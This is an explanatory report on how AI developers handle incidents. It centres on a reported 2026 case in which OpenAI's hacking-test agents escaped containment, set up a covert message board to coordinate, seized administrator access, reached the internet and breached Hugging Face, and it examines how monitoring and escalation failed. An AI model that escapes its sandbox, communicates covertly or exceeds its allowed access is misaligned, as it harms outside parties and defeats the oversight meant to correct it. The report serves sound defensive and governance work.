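# Information sharing and authority in incident response at AI developers

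## What an AI incident requires of a developer

Incident response is the work of containing a harmful event, limiting the damage and recovering from it. Companies that run large computer systems have done this for decades, mostly for intrusions, outages and data leaks. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to do it for events in which their own models did the damage, and in the summer of 2026 several of them had to do it in public. How well they respond depends partly on technical skill, but also on who may stop a test, who calls the company whose server the test has damaged, and whether the people making those decisions have the facts that a colleague on another team already has.

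### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its authorised limits in a way that could do so. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a narrower definition, counting only events involving the use of AI agents that directly or indirectly cause harm. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. The paper's examples are an agent that leaks private information after reading planted instructions, and one that makes unauthorised purchases. A definition that requires harm excludes an agent that gets into a stranger's server and does nothing there. The developer still has to respond to that event, because nobody can tell at the time that the agent has done nothing.

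Developers' own documents use more than one threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) reserves the term "systemic risk" for severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. For daily use, OpenAI keeps a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan with much broader definitions. The broader definitions make sense because responders have to start work before they know how large an event is.

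OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents being tested for their hacking ability escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, which led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in and tell Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July and has since conceded that earlier signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

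Other cases from 2026 include breaches linked to agents from Anthropic and Meta, mentioned in The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026), and a Google case, examined in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) also lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that came out after the Hugging Face breach.

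### The three functions

People in the command function set priorities and make the binding decisions. One of them, the incident commander, directs the response and assigns tasks, regardless of their usual rank. The technical function investigates and contains the incident. It draws on security, safety and engineering staff, and on alignment staff, who study whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. In the public-facing function, communications, policy and legal staff deal with governments, the press, users and affected parties, meaning people or organisations outside the developer that the incident has harmed or exposed.

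A developer does not need a separate department for each function. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* proposes that every test of a model have a security lead with the authority to stop the test and an incident lead who coordinates notification, evidence and repairs. In a small team, one person may hold several roles, as long as everyone knows what the duties are and how to pass on a warning.

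People outside the developer often join the response as well. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) puts the developer's technical, legal and security teams in the lead, with support from outside lawyers, forensic consultants and government agencies when needed. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's response in July had a similar structure, with teams from across the company reporting to its executives. Outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike assisted, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the models' behaviour. When this many people are involved, deciding who needs which information takes substantial work.

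### The first day of an invented incident

Suppose a developer leaves an internal-only model, one used in-house but not released, running overnight on programming tasks. At 02:40 an alert reaches the on-call responder, the employee on duty to receive and assess alerts. One run is sending traffic to an outside address, which its settings should prevent. She knows the run's number, the address and the volume of traffic, but not whether the research team loosened the settings on purpose, whether a human intruder has taken over the run, or who owns the server at that address. The researcher who set up the experiment could answer the question about the settings in a minute, but he is asleep.

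Stopping the run may waste several days of expensive computing, but leaving it alone may let the damage spread. This company's rules allow the on-call responder to stop any single run without asking, and she does so at 02:55. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, lists the tasks that accompany such a decision: withdraw the agent's credentials, cut its network access, freeze its pending work and copy its environment, then preserve the logs and conversation history. She makes the copies before anyone starts cleaning up, because a hasty repair could destroy the only evidence of what the agent did.

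At 03:30 she wakes the duty manager, who becomes incident commander and opens a shared incident record, a single dated log of facts, uncertainties and decisions that every team will work from. Little is confirmed so far. He has three engineers awake, too few to investigate every question at once, so he has them find out whether other runs are doing the same thing and leaves the question of why the agent did it for later.

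By 06:00 the technical function has findings for the commander. An alignment researcher has read the agent's written reasoning and found that it was looking for a file that its task required but nobody had supplied. She sees no sign of a human intruder. A security engineer has found similar traffic in two of another team's runs. The researcher calls the evidence only suggestive, and stopping every run of the model would hold up forty people's work for a week, but the commander decides to stop them all.

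The address belongs to a small firm that sells appointment software to dentists. At 08:30, before anyone at the developer has called, the firm posts a notice that somebody has attacked its systems. Forty minutes later, a journalist asks the developer for comment. The public-facing staff need to know what they can state as fact, which of the firm's accounts the agent used, and what the firm should do this morning to protect itself. They do not need details of the model's design or most of its reasoning. The lawyers also need to know when the developer became aware of the incident, because a legal deadline may run from that moment. It could be 02:40, when the alert arrived, or 06:00, when somebody understood it.

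At 09:30 the commander approves a call to the firm, and an engineer joins because the firm's first questions will be technical. The communications staff want to tell the journalist that the agent read no patient data. The engineers can say only that they have found no evidence that it did, so the commander limits the reply to that. At 16:00 the engineers discover that the agent had opened a list of patients' names, and the firm gets a second call within half an hour. By midnight the model is still off, the firm has changed its passwords, and nobody can yet explain why the run had network access.

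### Why ordinary security response fits badly

Much of that day would be familiar to any corporate security team, and developers should use what such teams know. According to OpenAI's technical report, limited access rights, separated systems and strong authentication matter as much as before. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises institutions to build on their existing response teams. But ordinary practice rests on assumptions that may not hold in an AI incident, most importantly that the attacker is someone other than the developer's own AI.

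The attackers in the Hugging Face incident were AI agents from OpenAI's own research. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only model, and OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

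A developer in this position has options that an ordinary burglary victim lacks. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down the workloads that used the internal-only model's family and had locked away the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model. These measures interrupt a research programme, and a security team usually lacks the authority to order them.

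The evidence also differs from that in a security investigation. Ezell and colleagues say investigators may need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. OpenAI also reviewed the written reasoning from past training and test runs to see how the behaviour had developed. That work requires people who understand how training shapes a model, and they may never have taken part in a security investigation.

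Different teams can see different problems in the same event. When an agent enters another company's server, security staff see an intrusion, while alignment staff see misalignment, meaning a model pursuing its task by means its developer did not intend. Safety staff may ask first whether anyone is in danger. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (2026), the company had separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, and at first understood the Hugging Face case "primarily as a security issue". In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that such behaviour does not always fit either category, and promises a protocol for misalignment within the safety plan.

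The label affected what OpenAI disclosed that summer. Its agents had also filled a dormant German-language wiki with roughly 18,000 posts, which OpenAI did not disclose until others had. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026), OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and had regarded the wiki as similar to examples it had already shared. For the Hugging Face incident, it followed a security playbook and went public the day after it made the connection. The two events differed greatly in severity, which accounts for some of the contrast, but OpenAI itself explained the choice by how it had categorized the wiki incident.

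Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, found that "security", "control" and "alignment" mean different things in different research communities, and warned that people without a common language may work in isolation. The experts they consulted ranked response playbooks third among their priorities for cost-effectiveness. Several authors work for firms that could profit from more spending on AI security, as the paper discloses, but the wiki case supports their point about language independently of the ranking. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found a related weakness in developers' published policies. They concentrate on prevention and sort their triggers by type of hazard, so a developer may have no plan for an incident that crosses from one hazard to another.

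The faster an incident moves, the more harm it can do while responders hesitate over how to label it. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials, taken full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. One had solved its assigned test problem three minutes before the shutdown began. Five and a half hours is not shockingly long for people to work out what an unusual alert means. OpenAI's timeline does not separate the hours spent investigating from any spent waiting for a decision, so it does not show how much faster the response would have been with a clearer chain of authority.

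Carrying out a decision to stop a run has since become very quick. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November. OpenAI says it prevents further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. A person or a monitoring system still has to decide to give that instruction.

Finally, someone outside the developer may discover the harm first. Hugging Face knew that it had suffered a break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents had committed one. The companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Neither company could have worked out what happened as quickly alone, which is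 a practical reason to call an affected party early, apart from any duty to warn it.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Once an incident extends beyond a company, several kinds of communication begin, and people tend to use their names interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes them.

| | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Ongoing, usually before any particular incident | Many-way, among developers, researchers, governments and civil society |
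| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight by public authorities | After an incident, within a set period | One-way, typically from a company to an authority |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | In real time, once somebody has identified the incident | Depends on the case |

Frontier Model Forum slides for a workshop two days later at NIST, the US standards agency, are a little more definite about response and describe its direction as two-way or many-way. In the invented case, calling the dental software firm is part of the response. Formally notifying a regulator would be reporting, and warning other developers about missing files in programming tests would be sharing.

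Confusing these creates problems. If describing a problem to other developers can trigger a legal duty to report it, the Forum argues, companies will describe fewer problems. If a reporting deadline assumes that the company already knows the root cause, the authority will get unreliable reports. A duty to report also does not by itself create a team that can respond. The Forum represents companies that would have to report, so its preference for narrow, precisely defined duties is unsurprising. But its point about deadlines holds up, because at 09:30 on the first day of the invented incident, the developer could have honestly reported very little about the cause.

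The Forum would leave many near-misses and minor anomalies to voluntary sharing, reasoning that too many small reports would obscure the serious ones. That can leave incidents like the German wiki without a clear duty to report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines for serious cybersecurity breaches and for serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) concluded that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026), together with six reports on its models' behaviour over the previous six months. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer still decides which events the public hears about.

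## Who has the authority to decide

During an incident, people must make many decisions, including what to disclose, while tired, short of facts and unsure whether they have the authority to decide. Decision rights, a written statement of who may make which decision, at least remove the doubt about authority. Fire services developed a way to assign these rights half a century ago, and many technology companies have since adapted it.

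### A single commander, from wildfires

Over 13 days in 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the fire agencies cooperated as best they could, but poor communication and coordination held them back. FIRESCOPE is a partnership of Californian and federal agencies formed to fix these problems. The U.S. Forest Service, one of the partners, reports that too many people reported to one supervisor, agencies used different terms and incompatible radios, and lines of authority were unclear. The worst problem was probably that objectives were unclear or nobody had set any.

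Congress approved money in 1971 for the research that led to the Incident Command System, and six Californian agencies joined the Forest Service in designing it a year later. They agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and used parts of the system on real wildfires in 1978. California's forestry department formally adopted it in 1980. By 1981 the major fire agencies of southern California were using it widely, and increasingly for emergencies other than fires.

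Under this system, the officer on the first engine to reach a fire becomes incident commander and does everything, from setting objectives to ordering supplies. As the fire grows, the commander hands parts of the job to others. *NIMS Basic* (2006), a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists the sections a commander can open. Operations fights the fire, planning tracks the situation and prepares for the next shift, logistics finds people and equipment, and finance and administration handles costs and records. A commander can add an intelligence section if the incident requires one. The next level up is responsible for any function without its own section, so a commander who never appoints a planning chief is still responsible for planning.

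Each person reports to one supervisor, and no supervisor should direct too many people. The number of people who report directly to a supervisor is called the span of control. FEMA's *NIMS Management* gives five as the best number and three to seven as the normal range, but lets supervisors depart from these figures.

Command can also pass to someone else when a shift ends or someone better suited arrives. Everyone has to know when this happens. Otherwise, two people may both believe they are in charge and give conflicting orders, or each may believe the other is in charge and give none.

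### Google's version for software

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, adapted the system for outages. Google's *Incident Response* dates the original to 1968, two years before the fires that begin FIRESCOPE's own timeline. In Google's version, the incident commander assigns the work and keeps track of the overall situation. An operations lead directs the repair, and a communications lead updates colleagues and handles inquiries. Both report to the commander. Whoever declares the incident usually starts as commander and holds every role that nobody else has taken. Google's *Managing Incidents* adds a planning role to arrange handovers and track temporary changes that will have to be undone later.

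AI developers should directly copy Google's rule that only the operations team changes the system during an incident. Google explains the rule with an invented outage. An engineer is trying to revive a failing service when a colleague, without telling her, phones someone else, who is sure he knows a fix and installs it. The remaining servers restart, pick up his change and crash. At an AI developer, a researcher might make a similar mistake by rerunning an experiment to see whether the agent misbehaves again, or an engineer might delete an agent's files while alignment staff still need them.

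In Google's second version of the story, Mary asks her colleague Sabrina to take command and continues the repair herself. Sabrina keeps a live document, sends the vice presidents regular updates so that they stop interrupting Mary, and tells late arrivals to put Mary's tasks first. At six in the evening they hand over to another office. Under Google's procedure, the outgoing commander asks, "You're now the incident commander, okay?", and stays on the call until the successor firmly agrees. Separating command from repair suits AI incidents well because the researcher who designed the experiment may be the only person who can explain it, and spending hours chairing calls would waste that knowledge.

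A real outage at Google was messier. At 6:41 a.m. Pacific time, Zara, an on-call engineer in London, received an alert that customers could not create new clusters, the groups of machines that run their software. She declared an incident 25 minutes later and became commander by default, but she set up no formal structure, and the first responders each investigated separately. By 9:10, a dozen people were in the chat channel and nobody had found the cause. Zara then handed command, before the usual handover time, to a colleague in Seattle who had more experience running incidents. He made her operations lead, appointed a communications lead and began assigning tasks. The team had a plausible cause by 9:56 and had cleared the errors by 12:11. Altogether, 41 people had appeared in the channel.

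Google concluded that the formal structure should have come sooner. That seems right, although the structure was not the only thing that helped. While colleagues worked on two repairs the new commander had assigned, an engineer followed up a third idea with another team and discovered that the faulty file was coming from Google's own storage. Unlike Malcolm, he reported his discovery to the channel, and the commander called in the team that owned the storage. A commander who forbids people to investigate on their own may never learn the cause of a problem.

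An incident commander can take charge only if someone declares an incident. In 2017 a Google developer noticed that new software for the company's smart speakers was requesting data far too often, and stopped its release. The team misidentified the cause and resumed the release. By the first weekend of June, half of users' requests were failing. Staff kept treating the problem as an ordinary bug even as complaints increased, and the engineers responsible for the speakers and those responsible for the servers misunderstood each other. To avoid this, *Managing Incidents* recommends declaring an incident if a second team has to help, customers can see the problem, or an hour of concentrated work has not solved it. The invented night alert at the AI developer would have met the first condition within minutes, because the on-call responder needed the research team to explain the run's settings.

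### What a hub saves and what it costs

One argument for having a commander is that it reduces the number of communication links between responders. Among 12 responders with no structure, any two might need to talk to each other, so there are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 possible links. If one of them is the commander and the other 11 report to that person, there are only 11 links. In general, *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links without a commander and *n* − 1 with one. For the 41 people in Google's chat channel, a commander would reduce the number from 820 to 40.

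This saving adds to the commander's workload. Suppose 11 people each send the commander an update every ten minutes, and each update takes a minute to absorb. The commander then has 11 minutes of reading for every ten minutes of incident and no time to decide anything. Limits on the span of control are supposed to prevent this overload. When a supervisor has too many people, FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* advises appointing subordinate supervisors or redistributing staff. With three leads under the commander and eight people under the leads, there are still 11 links, but the commander handles only three of them.

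Extra layers lose detail, however. If a security engineer has a fact that an alignment researcher under a different lead needs, it passes through the engineer's lead, the commander and the researcher's lead, which makes four retellings instead of one. If, for illustration, each retelling preserves 90 per cent of what matters, about 66 per cent reaches the researcher. The missing part may be a server name whose importance the managers in between did not recognise.

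Responders can share facts directly with each other even when orders come from the commander. Google regards keeping a live incident document as the commander's most important responsibility, and during the cluster outage the engineers moved their detailed debugging into a shared document and kept the chat channel for decisions. An AI developer can let the security engineer and the alignment researcher compare logs directly, as long as they record their findings in the shared incident record and let the commander decide whether to stop other runs.

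### Whether command structures work

The evidence for incident command is weaker than its popularity suggests. Groenendaal, Helsloot and Scholtens (2013), in *A Critical Examination of the Assumptions Regarding Centralized Coordination*, cite Bigley and Roberts (2001) among the advocates of temporarily centralised authority. Bigley and Roberts studied a fire department and concluded that incident command, though very bureaucratic, could produce flexible and reliable teams. But Groenendaal and colleagues found only a few studies with empirical evidence that the system works, most of them about brushfires. Much of the other research examined how senior commanders dealt with one another, but not whether this affected the crews at the scene.

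The paper also casts doubt on how much commanders control in the first hours. After a British railway accident in 1995, commanders chose one of three ways to get casualties to hospital, but responders used all three. Senior officers of the Amsterdam fire service reported having little control over their crews early in a large emergency, and could not recall this causing a problem. One of the paper's authors was a commander there, which gave him good access but means he was not a neutral observer. The paper also draws on studies of Swedish exercises, in which police, fire and ambulance crews mostly kept to their own tasks. The researchers found no sign that closer cooperation would have helped, because the services depended so little on each other.

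Groenendaal and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars are less critical of the system. Moynihan found that "the incident commander is not truly a commander" because people can decline to obey, but still thought responders needed somebody to direct resources and settle conflicts quickly. Boin and 't Hart thought the quality of communication mattered more than the formal structure, but considered the system a reasonable way to bring order.

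Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, reviewed the use of the Incident Command System in nine disasters and called it a partial solution. It worked best when its users already belonged to a community, the demands were routine for them and there was little improvisation. Studies of the system may disagree partly because they examine different things. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2017) attributes the disagreement to differing views of what kind of system it is, the scale of the disasters and how well responders put it into practice.

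An AI developer meets some of these conditions. Its staff work for one employer and can practise together, so they can become the kind of community that Buck and colleagues describe. But an agent breaking into another company's systems is not routine for anybody, and staff will improvise much of the response. The Swedish finding applies poorly to a developer, because its security and alignment staff depend on each other's evidence. The doubts about control in the first hours apply better, because at 02:40 the on-call responder is alone and the commander is asleep. Groenendaal and colleagues would give people at the scene a few simple decision rules and let coordination develop as they work. One such rule for a developer is a standing permission to stop any single run.

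The evidence is stronger for debriefs held afterwards, in which people go over what happened, discuss it and set goals for next time. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples with a total size of 2,136 and found that debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25 per cent over a control group. The average result was 0.67 standard deviations higher with a debrief than without. If results follow a bell curve, the average debriefed team or person did better than roughly 75 per cent of the control group. The studies came from settings such as the army, medicine and aviation, so the size of the effect at an AI developer is a guess. However, a debrief takes only an hour or two, so a much smaller benefit would still justify it.

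### OpenAI's revised plan

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that its response process needed clearer ownership. The misalignment protocol it promised in its August 2026 technical report will define severity triggers, which are behaviours that require escalation, and match the response to the seriousness of each. The triggers include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security. OpenAI will also name the teams that must take part and clarify who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a return to normal.

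Much of this is still planned or in progress. OpenAI "is developing" the triggers and "will identify" the teams, and its summary of the protocol does not assign any of the decisions to a specific job title. The following table shows rules that a finished version might contain, applied to the developer in the invented incident.

| Decision | Who may take it without asking | Condition |
|---|---|---|
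| Pause one run | On-call responder | Wakes the duty manager afterwards |
| Pause every run of a model | Incident commander | Informs the head of research |
| Isolate a system | Incident commander | Technical staff copy the evidence first, unless harm is spreading |
| Call an affected party | Incident commander | An engineer joins the call |
| Restart the work | A senior executive from outside the team that wants to restart | The technical function explains in writing why the fix should hold |

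Restarting requires the highest authority because a mistaken restart can let the harm resume, which is worse than losing time to an unnecessary pause. According to OpenAI's timeline, responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal software service, and took it offline. They rebuilt it with new restrictions, and the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route from the one the responders had known about and closed. A separate sign-off might not have caught this, but someone would have had to ask whether the agents' behaviour had changed or only the service.

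OpenAI is extending automated monitors that examine models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person has the authority to end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

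This means a responder no longer has to prove there is a problem before interrupting a colleague's work. The work stops unless the teams can show that nothing is wrong. If the 30-minute rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, a pause would have been due about five hours before the first shutdowns.

Thirty minutes can still be too long. On 11 July, agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC, and 26 minutes later, at 05:04, they had shared working credentials with other agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, which would have left ample time, but this assumes that the people paged would have acted. In June, on-call staff had investigated an alert about agents in a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The 30-minute rule covers alerts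 that may be false, so OpenAI will need its severity triggers to deal with alerts that are accurate but seem harmless to the person on duty.

Two bodies rank above the responders. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across OpenAI, assesses what new models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate. It also oversees the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety and security independently of management. OpenAI put the investigation and its repairs through this review process. As OpenAI describes them, neither body directs a response hour by hour. Sending a decision through the advisory group and then the leadership is sensible for questions such as whether to resume training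 a model, but it is far too slow for responding to an alert at 02:40.

Google's published chapters assign roles hour by hour, but only for service outages. They don't specify who at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, could halt a training run or tell an outside organization that a model had entered that organization's server. Mengesha finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, which suggests comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, Meta or xAI on who has authority once an incident begins. A capability threshold in a safety policy is little help to an on-call responder. She needs to know what she may stop alone and how long she may wait, and the company needs to have decided who can overrule her.

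### When stopping is worth the cost

A responder who has the authority to stop a run still has to decide whether to use it. A simple rule is to stop when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that continuing will cause a serious loss, *L* is the size of the loss that stopping would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping. Dividing both sides by *L* gives a threshold: stop when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If stopping wastes $50,000 of computing and staff time, and the possible loss is $20 million, the threshold is 50,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent. One chance in 400 is enough.

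Nobody on duty at night can estimate such a probability precisely, but the threshold is so low that a rough estimate is enough. A responder who thinks the risk is between 2 and 20 per cent can stop the run, because that whole range is above the threshold. The same reasoning supports the commander in the invented incident, who stopped every run of the model on evidence that his researcher called only suggestive. If a week's delay for forty people costs $200,000, the threshold rises to 1 per cent, but the risk implied by suggestive evidence is probably still higher.

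The threshold depends heavily on which losses *L* includes. If half the damage is already done when the alert arrives, stopping can save only $10 million, and the threshold doubles to 0.5 per cent. Suppose instead that $18 million of the $20 million would fall on the company whose servers the agent has entered. A developer that counts only its own $2 million will wait until the risk reaches 2.5 per cent, ten times the proper threshold of 0.25 per cent. The written rule should therefore state that other people's losses count in full, because a responder under pressure from her own research colleagues may not think of them.

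The main objection to such a low threshold is that most stops will be mistakes. At exactly 0.25 per cent, a team interrupts 399 harmless runs for every dangerous one. The 400 stops cost $20 million, the same as the loss they prevent, so the developer breaks even under the formula. But the formula leaves out the effect of each alarm on how people respond to later ones. People who have got out of bed for dozens of false alarms begin to answer slowly or to assume that the latest one is false too. This alert fatigue can lead staff to stop taking a strict rule seriously. Researchers who keep losing work may also look for ways to keep their experiments away from the monitors.

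These costs are real and belong in *C*. If each false stop does another $30,000 of damage by making staff less careful or less cooperative, the cost of stopping rises to $80,000 and the threshold to 0.4 per cent. That is still far below the probability at which most people would call harm likely, so the objection justifies some adjustment to the threshold but not waiting for proof.

Much of the fatigue also comes from being woken, and a responder deciding whether to stop a run is already awake. Fatigue is therefore mainly a reason to be selective about which alerts page someone at night. OpenAI's plan fits this reasoning. It reserves pages at any hour for the most severe alerts and gives the teams half an hour to dismiss false ones. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, which should make each stop less disruptive to unrelated work. A developer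 that records how many of its pages and stops were false alarms can adjust the thresholds for paging and stopping separately, and can see whether its responders answer more slowly as false alarms add up.

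## How a warning reaches the people who can act

Authority to stop a run is useful only to someone who knows of a reason to stop it. More than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some OpenAI staff had seen parts of what the agents were doing, and others saw more in late June and early July. OpenAI interrupted the tests for about two days, then restarted them.

### From signal to decision

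A warning usually passes through five steps. A person or a tool notices an event (detection). A responder judges how urgent it is (triage), works out what it means (interpretation), and passes it to someone with more authority or different expertise (escalation). Finally, somebody with the authority to act decides what to do (decision). In a small incident, one person may do all of this in ten minutes. In a large one, each step may belong to a different team, and the warning can be lost at any of them.

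Incidents go undetected when they happen where nobody is monitoring. OpenAI had long used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but mainly for models doing in-house programming rather than research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the monitoring was inadequate and that the researchers running the hacking tests got no alert about what their agents were doing.

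Triage goes wrong when an alarming signal resembles many harmless ones. Hacking tests make this especially likely, because agents told to attack things produce suspicious traffic all day. A responder who sees an agent scanning a network has to find out whether it is scanning the practice target or the company's own systems. In the middle of the night, the responder may be tempted to assume it is only the test.

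An alert is easily misread when only one kind of specialist looks at it. If agents in separate runs are leaving files for one another on a shared server, a security engineer may correct the server's configuration, consider the problem solved, and restart the tests that afternoon, even though the models have still learned to cooperate without permission.

Escalation often fails for ordinary reasons. The responder doesn't know whom to tell, assumes that someone else has already done it, or thinks an alert she has closed is not worth a manager's time. Sometimes a legal or security restriction stops her from passing on the details. A warning can also lose most of its content as people summarise it. After two summaries, "agents in separate runs are talking to each other and one may have reached the internet" can become "odd activity in a test, investigated, no action needed", which gives an executive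 no reason to ask for more detail.

At the last step, the decision-maker may disagree with the warning, prioritize a launch date over it, or fix a smaller problem than the one it described. The person who raised the warning often cannot tell what happened, because they may hear nothing back whether it was lost or rejected.

### What OpenAI's staff saw in May and June

According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May 2026 an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on an internal service that supplied agents with software, asking other agents for the file. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and then left their own. The notes grew into an improvised message board, although in many of these training environments OpenAI had given agents no way to communicate.

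By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI's rules did not allow. OpenAI has not named the team or said what it thought was happening or whether it told anybody. OpenAI also says the team saw "an agent" on the board, but the team would have known much less if it saw one agent leave one note than if it saw dozens of agents replying to each other.

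This was probably the most valuable warning OpenAI had. The model behind most of the later break-in was in training during the weeks when agents had the board and the unintended internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Alignment staff who heard about the board in May could have looked for this behaviour while the company was still training the model, whereas by July stopping a test could only contain it.

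On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before, and by 29 June they were running their own programs on it. OpenAI does not report that the on-call staff knew about the administrator rights, or about the internet access that the other team had seen a month earlier.

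The report also doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons. Its word "advised" could mean that they made the decision themselves or that they recommended it to somebody else who agreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. The omission matters most here because the staff's reasons would show what went wrong. If they thought the scanning was part of the exercise, OpenAI needs better ways to tell a test from an escape. If they knew it wasn't but thought the run was too valuable to interrupt, the problem lies in how they weighed the risk.

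### The restart in July

Late on 4 July, agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found an account and programs that did not belong there, and realised that someone or something had gained administrator-level control. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. WIRED noted that OpenAI has not explained why its monitoring took until 5 July to raise an alert about the outage.

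Responders repaired the service quickly. By 01:16 UTC on 6 July, they had a rebuilt version online without the weakness that had given agents administrator rights, and OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker the same day. OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service at about 13:00 UTC. Anyone checking that afternoon would have had some reason to think the repair had worked.

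The leaders in charge of detection and response did not know that the message board existed, or what it meant that agents were communicating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account that accompanied the technical report, adds that the rebuild cleared the board only as a side effect. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), which covers a conference talk OpenAI staff gave three weeks before that account, describes OpenAI as cutting off the agents' access to the board, which sounds deliberate. The difference matters because leaders who had removed a board on purpose would have known to watch for another. OpenAI's later account is more specific and more likely to be correct.

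It also matches what the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X in August. He said that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that the working theory that day was "wildly different" from what OpenAI has since learned. He added that there was always room for improvement and that the matter was obvious in hindsight.

His reply is hard to reconcile with the events of 27 June, when responders linked an alert to the same board. The responders may have understood what they saw but never told their leaders, or told them in a summary that left it out. Or they may have seen only files passing through a shared service, and OpenAI's investigators may have introduced the term "message board" later. OpenAI's wording makes the first explanation more likely but does not prove it. When WIRED asked why staff who knew about the board had not told Stuckey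 and other executives, a spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

The June alert was eight days old and concerned the same service. Regardless of what the June responders understood, searching for earlier alerts about that service should have been one of the first steps on 5 July. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone searched, who approved the restart on 7 July, or what that person had heard about the earlier events.

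Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board in the rebuilt service the same day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July without OpenAI's knowledge. By 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, one group at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, another had linked a message board to agents, and a third had found an internal service under hostile control. OpenAI has not said whether the people who contacted Hugging Face knew any of this.

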